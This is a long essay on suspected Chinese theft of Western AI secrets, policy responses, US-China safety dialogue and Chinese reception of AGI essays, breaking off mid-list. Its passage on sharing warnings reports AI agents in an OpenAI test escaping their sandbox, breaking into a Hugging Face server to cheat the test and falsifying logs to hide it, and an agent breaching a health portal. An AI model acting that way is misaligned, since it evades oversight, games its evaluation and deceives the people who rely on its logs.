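China has the motive and the means to steal AI secrets. Western countries accuse it of taking designs for the F-35 fighter, special foam for submarines and genetically modified corn seed, all of which Beijing denies. It would be odd if its intelligence services had ignored the companies that build frontier models. In September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that a Chinese research institute had been funding British academic work on AI and passing that work to China's main spy agency, Mint reports. More than 100 academics may have helped without knowing it.

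Victims can also take years to notice espionage. Marriott announced in November 2018 that intruders had been inside its Starwood hotels' reservation network since 2014, and the US attorney general, William Barr, later attributed the intrusion to China. A case involving human agents took about as long to surface. In 2021 someone approached Yuance Chen, who lived in Oregon, about a vague opportunity involving China. According to court documents, the Ministry of State Security assigned him to recruit US Navy personnel. In 2023 his wife photographed the names of recent recruits inside a recruiting station in California. The authorities arrested Chen and an associate in 2025, and both pleaded guilty.

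The two cases show that four years can pass before spying becomes public. We can't infer a typical delay from them, because we know only about cases that came to light, and the FBI may have been watching Chen long before it arrested him. If spies entered an AI company today and lasted as long, the public would hear of it around 2030. An intrusion that came to light in late 2026 after the same delay would have begun around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, before most of today's valuable secrets existed.

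A company that does find an intruder has reasons to keep quiet. An announcement may alarm customers and investors, invite lawsuits and let the intruder know what the company has noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic each expected to seek a valuation above $1 trillion when they went public, so bad news could cost them a lot of money. OpenAI did not report a 2023 hack to the authorities, according to Improve the News' *OpenAI Data Stolen in 2023 Hack*. Both companies have openly accused Chinese firms of distillation, but reporting abuse of a product does not mean admitting that the company's own defences failed.

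Finally, governments may know of thefts that they cannot discuss. If an agency learns of a theft by intercepting Chinese messages, it could lose that source by disclosing the theft. Officials who sound certain may therefore have better evidence than they can show.

The July hearing gives some reason to doubt that there is much of this hidden evidence. H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told the committee that American counterintelligence had fallen behind because it focused so heavily on terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. *Мишень номер один — не Пентагон, а стартапы* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the hearing, reports that the United States still has no counterintelligence programme specifically for the AI industry. Weak counterintelligence makes it more likely that thefts went unnoticed, but less likely that the government has secret proof of them. People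 who argue both that the agencies were negligent and that they must have such proof are therefore using arguments that weaken each other.

### What silence can tell us

All this explains why we might hear nothing about a theft that happened. But it is a mistake to treat the lack of reports as a sign of the thieves' skill, as some people do. A small calculation shows why.

Suppose we start with a 50% estimate that Chinese intelligence has copied the weights of a certain frontier model, and that such thefts become public 10% of the time. Among 200 companies in this position, 100 would have had their weights stolen, and ten of those thefts would be public. Of the 190 companies with no reported theft, 90 would still have lost their weights. That is about 47%, so the absence of a report barely lowers the original estimate.

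If 80% of thefts become public, only 20 of the 100 robbed companies stay silent, along with the 100 that lost nothing. The chance that a silent company has lost its weights is then 20 in 120, or about 17%.

In general, if *p* is the starting probability of a theft and *d* is the chance that a theft would have become public by now, the probability of a theft after hearing nothing is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). The table also gives the results for someone who starts at Coxon's 90%.

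| Chance that a theft would be public by now | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 17% | 64% |

Silence cannot raise the estimated probability of theft. A company that lost nothing has no theft to report, so it is at least as likely to be silent as a company that lost its weights. If thefts rarely become public, silence is only weak evidence against theft. Someone who is 90% sure of theft must have other grounds, such as China's record or the state of the labs' defences.

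In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov could infer a secret project from the silence of nuclear physicists abroad, because without one they would have kept publishing. An AI company's silence about theft is not evidence of theft, because a company with none to report would also be silent.

The calculation leaves open how often thefts become public, which depends on what the thieves took, when they took it and how they use it. We can infer almost nothing from the absence of reports about a theft last month, but rather more from the absence of reports about one in 2020, because it has had longer to come out. If a Chinese company sold access to a stolen model, customers and rivals could examine the model's behaviour and might recognise it, but they would have little evidence of the theft if the company quietly adopted a stolen training method.

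### From "could" to "did"

Coxon said in his interview that China could hack the companies at any time and that it already had spies inside them. Only the second claim is about something that has happened, since the first is a judgement about defences and attackers. But the first seems to make the second likely, because a government that badly wants something and can take it usually will.

But the lack of any theft so far would not show that the weights are safe, because an intelligence service with a way into a company may prefer not to use it yet. Copying several terabytes of weights risks setting off an alarm, after which the company would look for the opening and close it. If the service expects a much better model next year, it has reason to wait. Aschenbrenner feared a later theft of this kind far more than the theft of GPT-4.

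Anthropic says that three Chinese companies sent its Claude models more than 16 million prompts to help train their own products. A company that held Claude's weights could have generated as many answers as it liked on its own computers, without disguising its accounts. This suggests that the three companies did not have the weights of the models they were prompting. It is weaker evidence about the Ministry of State Security, which might hold stolen weights without sharing them with commercial firms.

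Even in the most prominent cases, people can mistake suspicion for fact. Jensen Huang lost his post as head of the chip company Nvidia in autumn 2026 after admitting to an affair with a business associate, Alice Huang. US officials suspect that she was working with Chinese intelligence, an allegation China's foreign ministry calls unsubstantiated. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at the British intelligence service MI6, thought Jensen Huang would have been a target for Chinese intelligence. But he told Mint that nobody had offered solid evidence either way on whether Alice Huang was an agent, "so we just don't know."

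### From "some" to "most"

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. People who think China has most of the important information usually treat such cases as a small fraction of the total. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses security threats for companies, told Mint that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He was speaking after an OpenAI employee was arrested and accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The employee was Saudi, and prosecutors had not charged him with acting for any government. One arrest is a reason to look for other spies, but it doesn't show how many there are or which country they serve.

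David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2026 that Beijing's campaign was "instrumental" in China's economic and military rise, according to Mangalorean's *US warns China stealing AI secrets*. The campaign he described combined hacking and human spies with academic partnerships and commercial investment, much of which is legal. Even if he is right about the past few decades, that would not show what share of AI companies' current secrets China holds. Coxon also attributed China's speed in AI to copying and stealing from the United States, but counted distillation as a significant part of that.

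The absence of public cases is also stronger evidence against many thefts than against one. If a single theft has a 10% chance of becoming public, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent thefts will. Suppose we think it equally likely that there were ten thefts of a certain kind or none. If we hear of none, the chance that there were ten falls from 50% to about 26%, whereas for a single theft it fell only to 47%. This assumes that the thefts are independent, which they may not be, since one undetected spy or hacked server could yield a hundred secrets without any of the thefts becoming public.

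China would therefore need lasting access in the right places, not just many separate thefts, to have most of what matters. An algorithmic insight may lose its value within weeks, so someone who copied everything in January might hold little of importance by December. A spy can also see only what he has access to. The Financial Times reported that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI separates parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Because of such barriers, one spy in a company of thousands does not necessarily give Beijing everything the company knows, though they will not stop a researcher who works behind them.

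We think the public evidence makes it almost certain that Chinese intelligence services are trying to steal secret AI information, and quite likely that they have had some success. The evidence isn't enough to estimate with confidence how much they have. They may have most of it, but nobody has shown this publicly.

### Three policies from one assumption

Suppose it is true anyway. People who assume that China can take what it wants have drawn opposite conclusions about what to do.

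Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm a16z with Andreessen, argues that the United States should stop withholding AI information and embrace open models. According to the firm's summary, *Ben Horowitz* (2026), Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets was "always a delusion", and the attempt locked up American innovation while Chinese open-weight models spread. The firm invests in AI companies, some of which would benefit from free models. The argument also treats Chinese nationality as proof of disloyalty.

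Even without that flaw, the argument depends on the premise that publication would give China nothing it does not already get from theft. For that to be true, spies would have to steal almost everything and pass it on quickly to the people who can use it. A secret held by the Ministry of State Security may never reach the engineers at DeepSeek, or may reach them late and without the details that make it work, whereas a published paper reaches every Chinese laboratory on the same day, along with Russia and North Korea.

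Others would protect far more. At the July hearing Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, said intelligence agencies now had to defend private laboratories, chipmakers and software developers as well as government offices. Shedd called for government and industry to work together to guard the "crown jewels" of American technology. Coxon wants AI companies to vet their staff much more thoroughly, and NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he would consider hiring rules like those of the aerospace industry. He expects a ban on Chinese citizens, which saddens him because they are his friends. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses at Shedd's hearing also cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

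More protection makes sense only if it can work and if future secrets are worth more than those already lost. The second condition is fairly easy to accept because AI methods become outdated so quickly. The first is harder to accept, because if Chinese services can get past any defence a company could build in time, the money is wasted. People who want better security can therefore believe that China is able to take what it wants now, but not that it always will be.

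Coxon also wants to slow the race down. In his view an American lead gives no lasting advantage, because China can steal the latest advances and catch up whenever it likes. He thinks slowing American laboratories would slow China too, since so much of its progress comes from copying them. He proposes an international agreement on how developers divide their resources between making AI more capable and making it safe.

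This conclusion depends on how much China relies on American work. If Chinese laboratories could keep up their pace alone, an American pause would let them catch up without stealing anything. The conclusion also assumes that a short lead is of little use, whereas Aschenbrenner thought even a few months could be decisive. Coxon's two recommendations partly undercut each other, because if better vetting kept spies out, an American lead would be safer and theft would be a weaker reason to stop racing. His main reason for wanting a slowdown, that AI itself may be dangerous, does not depend on spies.

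The Trump administration has accused China of copying American models and still rejects calls to slow down, citing competition with China. Bessent compared China to a pupil who copies a neighbour's homework and so can never get a higher mark than the neighbour. This supports continuing to race if Chinese laboratories only copy, but a laboratory that combined stolen methods with good research of its own could overtake the company it stole from.

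## The case for telling China about the dangers

Some people want to keep model weights and algorithmic insights secret but tell Chinese officials, companies and scientists what Western developers have learned about how AI systems fail.

An OpenAI accident in July 2026 illustrates the kind of danger that supporters of sharing have in mind. The company was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no way out to the internet. Colin Kahl of Stanford University summarised OpenAI's account in the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. He said the models reached the open internet, got into a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to steal information that would help them cheat on the test. This account gives Chinese engineers good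 reason to check their own sandboxes without helping them build the models that escaped.

### Why accidents in China matter elsewhere

The argument begins with the claim that a serious AI accident in China would also hurt people in other countries. RAND's January 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* lists three dangers that would cross borders: the spread of dangerous biotechnology, military crises that begin when an autonomous weapon fails, and large accidents in economies that depend on AI.

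The best evidence so far comes from American systems. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part in the Hugging Face break-in and falsified logs to hide it, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents show that a company's failed test can cause problems in another country, though they are not evidence of how careful Chinese companies are. If a Chinese agent had broken into an American government portal, Washington might have taken it for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought it unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not attacked deliberately.

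Another argument for telling China is that developers who know of a danger are less likely to cause it. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Kahl that Chinese companies that distill American models often copy a capability without its safeguards. She said the resulting models readily allow uses that American companies work hard to prevent. If capabilities reach China anyway and Americans say nothing about the dangers, Chinese developers will have stronger models but no better understanding of what can go wrong.

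Baker works for a competitor of these companies, and a company may release a permissive model knowing that it helps hackers, because the victims will be someone else's customers. Warnings should therefore work best when the danger threatens the developer or its own government. Tarun Chhabra, Baker's counterpart at Anthropic, expects the Chinese Communist Party to become worried at some point about models that can hack China's own infrastructure or get around its internet censorship. Loss of control is also a danger of this kind, since a company gains nothing from a model that escapes its control.

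Finally, governments need a shared understanding of the risk before they can agree on what to do about it. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media commentator 玉渊谭天 wrote that Washington and Beijing cannot coordinate until they agree on what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. The commentator added that without incident reports, there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop.

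OpenAI can warn Chinese engineers by publishing a blog post, but an agreement requires each government to know that the other accepts the same facts. Officials can usually learn that only by talking to each other.

### Sharing the lock but not the bomb

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with its main rival, the Soviet Union, basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains why this was possible, drawing on *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

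According to RAND, American policymakers withheld the devices from Pakistan because they feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall risk. RAND also says that cooperation with Pakistan and China suffered because their experts had little earlier contact with American experts, while Soviet experts had more.

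If the missing contacts were the main obstacle, meetings with Chinese AI experts now would make it easier to share something important later, and RAND recommends such meetings. But if American officials refused because they feared how Pakistan would use the devices, more meetings might not have changed their minds.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a lock is separate from the bomb it secures, while many AI safety methods change the model itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model both better behaved and more useful. A rule for isolating dangerous tests is much more like the lock, since a company can adopt it without improving its model.

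### What RAND would discuss and what it would avoid

RAND's commentary applies this distinction and classes talks on risk management, incident reporting and the running of a government safety institute as relatively safe. It puts two other topics in the same group: "red lines", the points at which a model's abilities or behaviour should cause greater concern, and "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises certain precautions if a model reaches a certain ability. Officials can discuss all of these without explaining how to train a model.

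RAND is more wary of sharing technical safety research, for several reasons. A developer can use human feedback to instil the Chinese Communist Party's ideology as easily as a commitment to free speech. A test of whether a model can conduct cyberattacks can help train a model to conduct them. Even mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese developers because export controls limit their access to chips.

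RAND also worries that better "seatbelts and brakes" might encourage Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously", even if the safety method adds nothing to a model's abilities. American officials had the same fear about Pakistan. More controllable AI would be more attractive to the Chinese military, and a system that is somewhat safer but still unreliable could start a crisis.

Suppose a safety method halves the chance that an AI system causes a serious accident, from 2% a year to 1%, and that Chinese organisations respond by running 300 such systems instead of 100. The expected number of accidents rises from two a year to three. If they run only 150 systems, the expected number falls to 1.5. In this example, sharing the method reduces accidents as long as the number of systems less than doubles. RAND's worry is plausible, but nobody has measured how strongly safety methods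 affect deployment.

The worry applies much less to warnings. People have a reason to use AI more when a method makes it more reliable, but to wait when they read that an AI system broke out of its sandbox. So the case for telling China about dangers is stronger than the case for helping it remove them, at least while that help would make risky systems seem ready for use.

### What cooperation would reveal

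Bucknall and colleagues write that working with a rival on safety might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other strategic technology or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They think rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not rule out the last two.

Verification means checking a claim, such as a company's statement of how much compute it used to train a model. A method for checking this probably would not help anyone build a better model. But inspectors who visited a data centre could learn what hardware it contains, where the hardware is vulnerable and how the operators protect the site. Designing a verification device for AI chips could also require detailed knowledge of the chips.

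Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as an example of how to limit what inspectors see. Under it, countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The country below can inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist that the visitors use one of its own. An AI inspection could likewise be designed to answer one agreed question and record nothing else.

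Protocols, or written procedures, reveal little when they set down what both sides already know. One example is a common definition of an "AI incident". Existing incident databases rely on news reports, so they miss accidents that companies have kept quiet. A protocol could state which facts a developer must report and to whom. The researchers even see room for common standards for guarding model weights, because countries already cooperate on cryptographic standards while keeping their own security arrangements confidential. Americans would have a reason to help China with this, since weights stolen from a Chinese company could also reach criminals.

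Evaluations of dangerous abilities reveal more. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and the methods they find can be useful outside testing. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers now build that instruction into some models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives a developer who wants that ability a way to measure progress. Tests of whether a model produces false or biased content carry less of this risk.

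RAND would mostly avoid cooperation on technical matters, while Bucknall and colleagues place one technical field, verification, among the easiest areas for cooperation. They agree about much of the rest, and both base their conclusions on reasoning and historical examples rather than on measurements of what past cooperation leaked. Bucknall and colleagues leave the specific benefits of cooperation in each area for later work, so they can help a government identify which projects look less dangerous but not judge whether the benefits justify the risks.

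### Toner's warning about secrecy as an excuse

Toner drew a similar line in her Senate testimony in April 2026. The hearing was about Chinese theft of American innovation, and she described several thefts from AI companies. But she also warned that companies must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that could help governments and the public understand and reduce the risks.

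The safety information on Toner's list contains few trade secrets, and a rival cannot rebuild a model from a report of a failed safety test. Toner would not force companies to reveal things that damage their competitiveness, such as training methods or full datasets. She complained that companies decide for themselves what to tell outsiders about their progress, when and in what form.

She described three ways a company can share information. It can publish the information, which informs outsiders most but works poorly for sensitive material. It can give the information directly to the US government. Or it can let an independent auditor examine the material in the company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement.

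Toner did not propose telling China any of this. But anything an American company publishes can also be read in Beijing, so what Chinese readers learn depends largely on whether the company publishes information or gives it only to the government. If OpenAI publishes its reasons for thinking a model safe and gives the details of a bioweapons test only to the government, Chinese engineers get the reasoning without the details. American officials can then decide separately whether China should hear about the test, and if so, they need a way to tell Chinese officials.

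### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments began setting one up in September 2026. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the Trump administration's first round of AI talks with China, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The governments had tried before under President Biden, with talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

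After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither quoted passage defines "incident". An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer the call.

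Paul Triolo, the specialist in Chinese technology policy who criticised Coxon's claim about spies, told VOA that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents so that it knew about them. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea.

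The plans for November went further. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Depending on the details, this could be fairly harmless or close to what RAND and Bucknall and colleagues warn about. Officials could agree that developers should test for cyber abilities before release, and when to involve the government, without revealing much. If they explained how American testers get a model to hack as well as it can, they would hand over a useful technique.

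Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond the 2024 agreement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But neither government explained how the new agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

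Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The summit produced promises about military AI and future guardrails, but no published procedure for sharing safety information. The governments had scheduled the next round of their officials' separate dialogue for 27 November, eight days after the presidents met.

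The administration is trying to do what this side of the dispute recommends, discussing dangers with China while restricting what China could use to build stronger models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

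### Bad faith and one-way traffic

Critics object that China could exploit such cooperation. If Chinese and American engineers design a verification system together, one side might hide a flaw that lets its government fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest building these systems in public and paying people to find flaws. They acknowledge that Chinese companies and officials have sometimes bent international technical standards to their advantage, but consider this the exception.

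An incident channel is open to simpler abuse. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that incidents could be accidents in AI research or deliberate attacks. A government caught in a cyberattack could use the channel to blame an escaped agent, and the other side would have to decide whether to believe it. A phone call alone cannot settle that, so the two governments would need technical evidence, such as the agent's logs, which might expose how the model works. Triolo therefore thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information.

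Bad faith matters less for warnings than for agreements. If an American company reports that a certain kind of test is dangerous, a Chinese company can avoid the danger whether or not its government is honest. But a promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions does little good if one side breaks it unnoticed.

Others object that most of the information would flow to China. RAND agrees that the United States clearly leads in technical safety, so China would probably gain more from an exchange of research. But RAND says Americans could learn from China's experience with non-technical measures such as incident reporting. American and Chinese scientists have also learned from each other for years. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign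 co-authors.

An exchange can be worthwhile without being equal. The United States did not need a Soviet design in return for its own nuclear weapons lock, because it benefited if the lock made an accidental nuclear explosion less likely. Likewise, American companies gain from a warning that prevents an accident in Shanghai, even if they hear nothing back. This holds only if the warning makes an accident less likely and does not help the Chinese company much in other ways.

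Supporters of sharing sometimes add that China's researchers will discover most of the same things anyway. RAND, like Aschenbrenner, answers that even a few months' delay could matter for technical secrets. But the same delay is a reason to share warnings, because if Chinese engineers would take six months to discover a danger themselves, they might cause an accident in the meantime.

However, a warning about AI often also makes the technology more attractive. Toner wanted companies to disclose figures on automated AI research so that an intelligence explosion could not begin in secret. A safety researcher in Beijing might see those figures as a reason for caution, but an official there might decide to spend more on AI because of them. Someone who fears an attention hazard could therefore support telling China about failed tests and escaped agents but want to withhold these figures.

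## Whether Western discussion still alerts Beijing

An American essay can alert Chinese officials to the importance of advanced AI only if they haven't already heard the argument. In November 2024, when Gwern and Hsu disagreed about Beijing's plans, one could at least argue that Chinese officials hadn't. Since then the Chinese state has written AGI into a national plan, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on the country's best models. Chinese leaders plainly know that AI matters, but it is less clear whether they share the belief, common in Washington and San Francisco, that AGI is near and that whoever builds it first will dominate.

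### What Chinese readers have seen

Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, studied how mainland Chinese media covered four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years, including Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligent AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, imagines a race between the United States and China. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, describes the main dangers of powerful AI and possible defences.

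| Essay | Chinese articles found | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | hundreds of thousands |
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | hundreds of thousands |
| *AI 2027* | more than 20 | over 1 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | more than 20 | over 1 million |

Most of Duff's 61 sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. The liveliest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads about *AI 2027* drew nearly 200,000 views and those about Amodei's essay nearly 280,000. View counts are only a rough measure of readership, since one enthusiast may read several summaries. Some of the interest had little to do with AI policy. Aschenbrenner's essay, for example, got a second wave of coverage about a year after publication because his hedge fund was doing well.

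Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essays' claims. He found the summaries mostly serious and sympathetic, even towards Amodei, who supports American chip controls and calls the Chinese Communist Party a threat. But only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% among sources on *AI 2027* and 18% among those on *The Adolescence of Technology*. One translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". The financial outlet Wall Street News published nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Party.

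Duff thinks individual writers and editors decided on most of these cuts themselves. The originals are freely accessible in China, and some Chinese sources discuss the China passages openly, which would be odd if the state had ordered their removal. Editors may be protecting themselves, or they may know that their readers prefer technology to geopolitics.

The cuts matter because they remove the passages that most worry people who fear an attention hazard. Readers of the edited versions learn that very powerful AI may arrive soon and escape control, but they often don't learn that Americans expect it to settle their rivalry with China.

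An earlier survey, however, examined nine Chinese items about *AI 2027*, mostly from the first days after the scenario appeared in April 2025, and concluded that engagement with all of them was low. One video had 105 views and one blog post had 24. But the nine items included a Zhihu thread with more than 155,000 views, and the survey had no readership figures for an article that ran on WeChat, Sina Finance and the state-owned outlet The Paper. Duff looked at a longer period, three more essays and the large WeChat accounts, which probably explains most of the difference. The survey also found that many writers had removed China from the story. One writer who kept China in the story cited the scenario's prediction that the country would wake up to AGI in mid-2026, and asked whether it hadn't woken up already.

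### From readers to rulers

Neither count shows what the leadership believes. Duff found little coverage or discussion by state-affiliated bodies, though the news outlet The Paper covered two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. He cites research by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation, on how academics, journalists and company researchers digest foreign debates and bring them into Chinese policy. The essays could plausibly reach officials this way, but Duff does not show that they persuaded any.

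It is also unclear why the censors left the essays alone. The leadership may not have regarded AGI as a sensitive subject, or too few people may have been reading the essays to matter. The April 2025 survey suggested watching for the state to block foreign forecasts, tighten control over domestic discussion or issue its own official line. When Duff published in May 2026, all four essays were still accessible and he saw no coherent state narrative about advanced AI.

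In September 2026 Chinese official bodies responded directly to a new essay by Amodei. The essay, published on Saturday 12 September, called for slower AI development and continued restrictions on chip sales to China. The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" the next day, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). On Monday the foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily, another state newspaper, described American executives' calls for restraint as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance.

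State media focused on the passages about China, whereas commercial outlets had tended to cut such passages from earlier essays. State media also treated the warnings as a ploy. The Chinese state therefore reads prominent Western essays within a day or two, but it does not necessarily believe them.

### What the state has put on paper

Beijing was interested in AI before any of these essays appeared, so Western talk about AGI since 2022 cannot have first drawn Xi Jinping's attention to AI. In October 2018, four years before ChatGPT, he told the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, that AI was a key strategic lever for winning the global competition in technology.

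It is less clear whether he was thinking of AGI. The State Council's AI development plan of 2017 includes research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of general AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* treats the reference to general AI as the start of a steady pursuit of AGI. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, pointed out on his blog High Capacity that the reference appears once, in passing. The Chinese term can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI, and Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks the weaker meaning was a safe reading in 2017.

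The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 quickly got the leadership's attention. Within weeks, the company's head, Liang Wenfeng, was invited to meet Premier Li Qiang and Xi, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) recount in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. In April Xi held another Politburo session on AI and told his colleagues to seize the opportunity and win the advantage. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive and act in the physical and social world, briefed the meeting. A Chinese success seems to have raised AI's standing more than any foreign argument did, and China will keep having successes whatever Westerners publish.

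The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Qian argues that the term can no longer mean just general-purpose models, because the plan mentions those separately. This is the best documentary evidence that Gwern's view that the leadership has no AGI target is out of date, although exploring pathways to AGI is much less than a crash programme to build it.

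Warnings about AI have reached Beijing as well. In February 2025 a group of prominent Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, presenting it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Singer and colleagues trace the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who had worried about AI since the late 2010s and gained standing at home by joining foreign meetings and statements, such as Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The association speaks for China abroad and advises the government, but it showed few signs of testing Chinese models itself. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backed it largely to gain a seat in international discussions.

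Official documents had described loss of control even earlier. A safety framework issued under China's internet regulator in September 2024 said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Officials who have read it know the basic idea of an intelligence explosion, whether or not they believe it.

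### The spy chief's article

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, published a long article on AI in the internet regulator's magazine. Cowhig (2026) translated its opening in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new one for rivalry between major powers. He wants China to mobilise resources nationwide and rely on itself, but also to keep an "application-oriented approach".

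Most of the dangers Chen describes come from people using AI against the Party. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) lists deepfakes, fabricated political rumours, automated spying and software that finds and exploits flaws in Chinese systems. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as risks to critical infrastructure. According to Dima's *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* (2026), he also wrote that the American military's use of AI in the war between Israel and Iran had fundamentally changed how wars are fought.

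The article strongly suggests that the ministry considers AI important, but it is weaker evidence that the ministry believes in a race to AGI. Mint reports that Chen concludes whoever masters AI will have "grasped the pulse of the times", which makes him sound like Aschenbrenner. In Cowhig's translation, the phrase refers to seizing opportunities in new economic sectors such as AI, and it appears near the beginning, in a summary of Xi's views. The reports of the article describe fears of subversion, hacking and smarter weapons, all of which AI could bring without matching human experts in every field.

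Chen's article appeared the day after Amodei's essay but did not mention the American calls to slow down. There is no sign that he timed it as a reply. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that the article showed Beijing approaching safety talks as an adversary, according to Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*. A public article by a spy chief is partly a message to foreign governments and Chinese companies, so it may not give his full private assessment.

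### China begins to withhold

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the draft would ban exports of AI agents designed for defence and critical infrastructure, and of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. The ban would also cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

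Other advanced models would need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the restrictions would apply to weights, source code and training techniques if a model passes any one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing;
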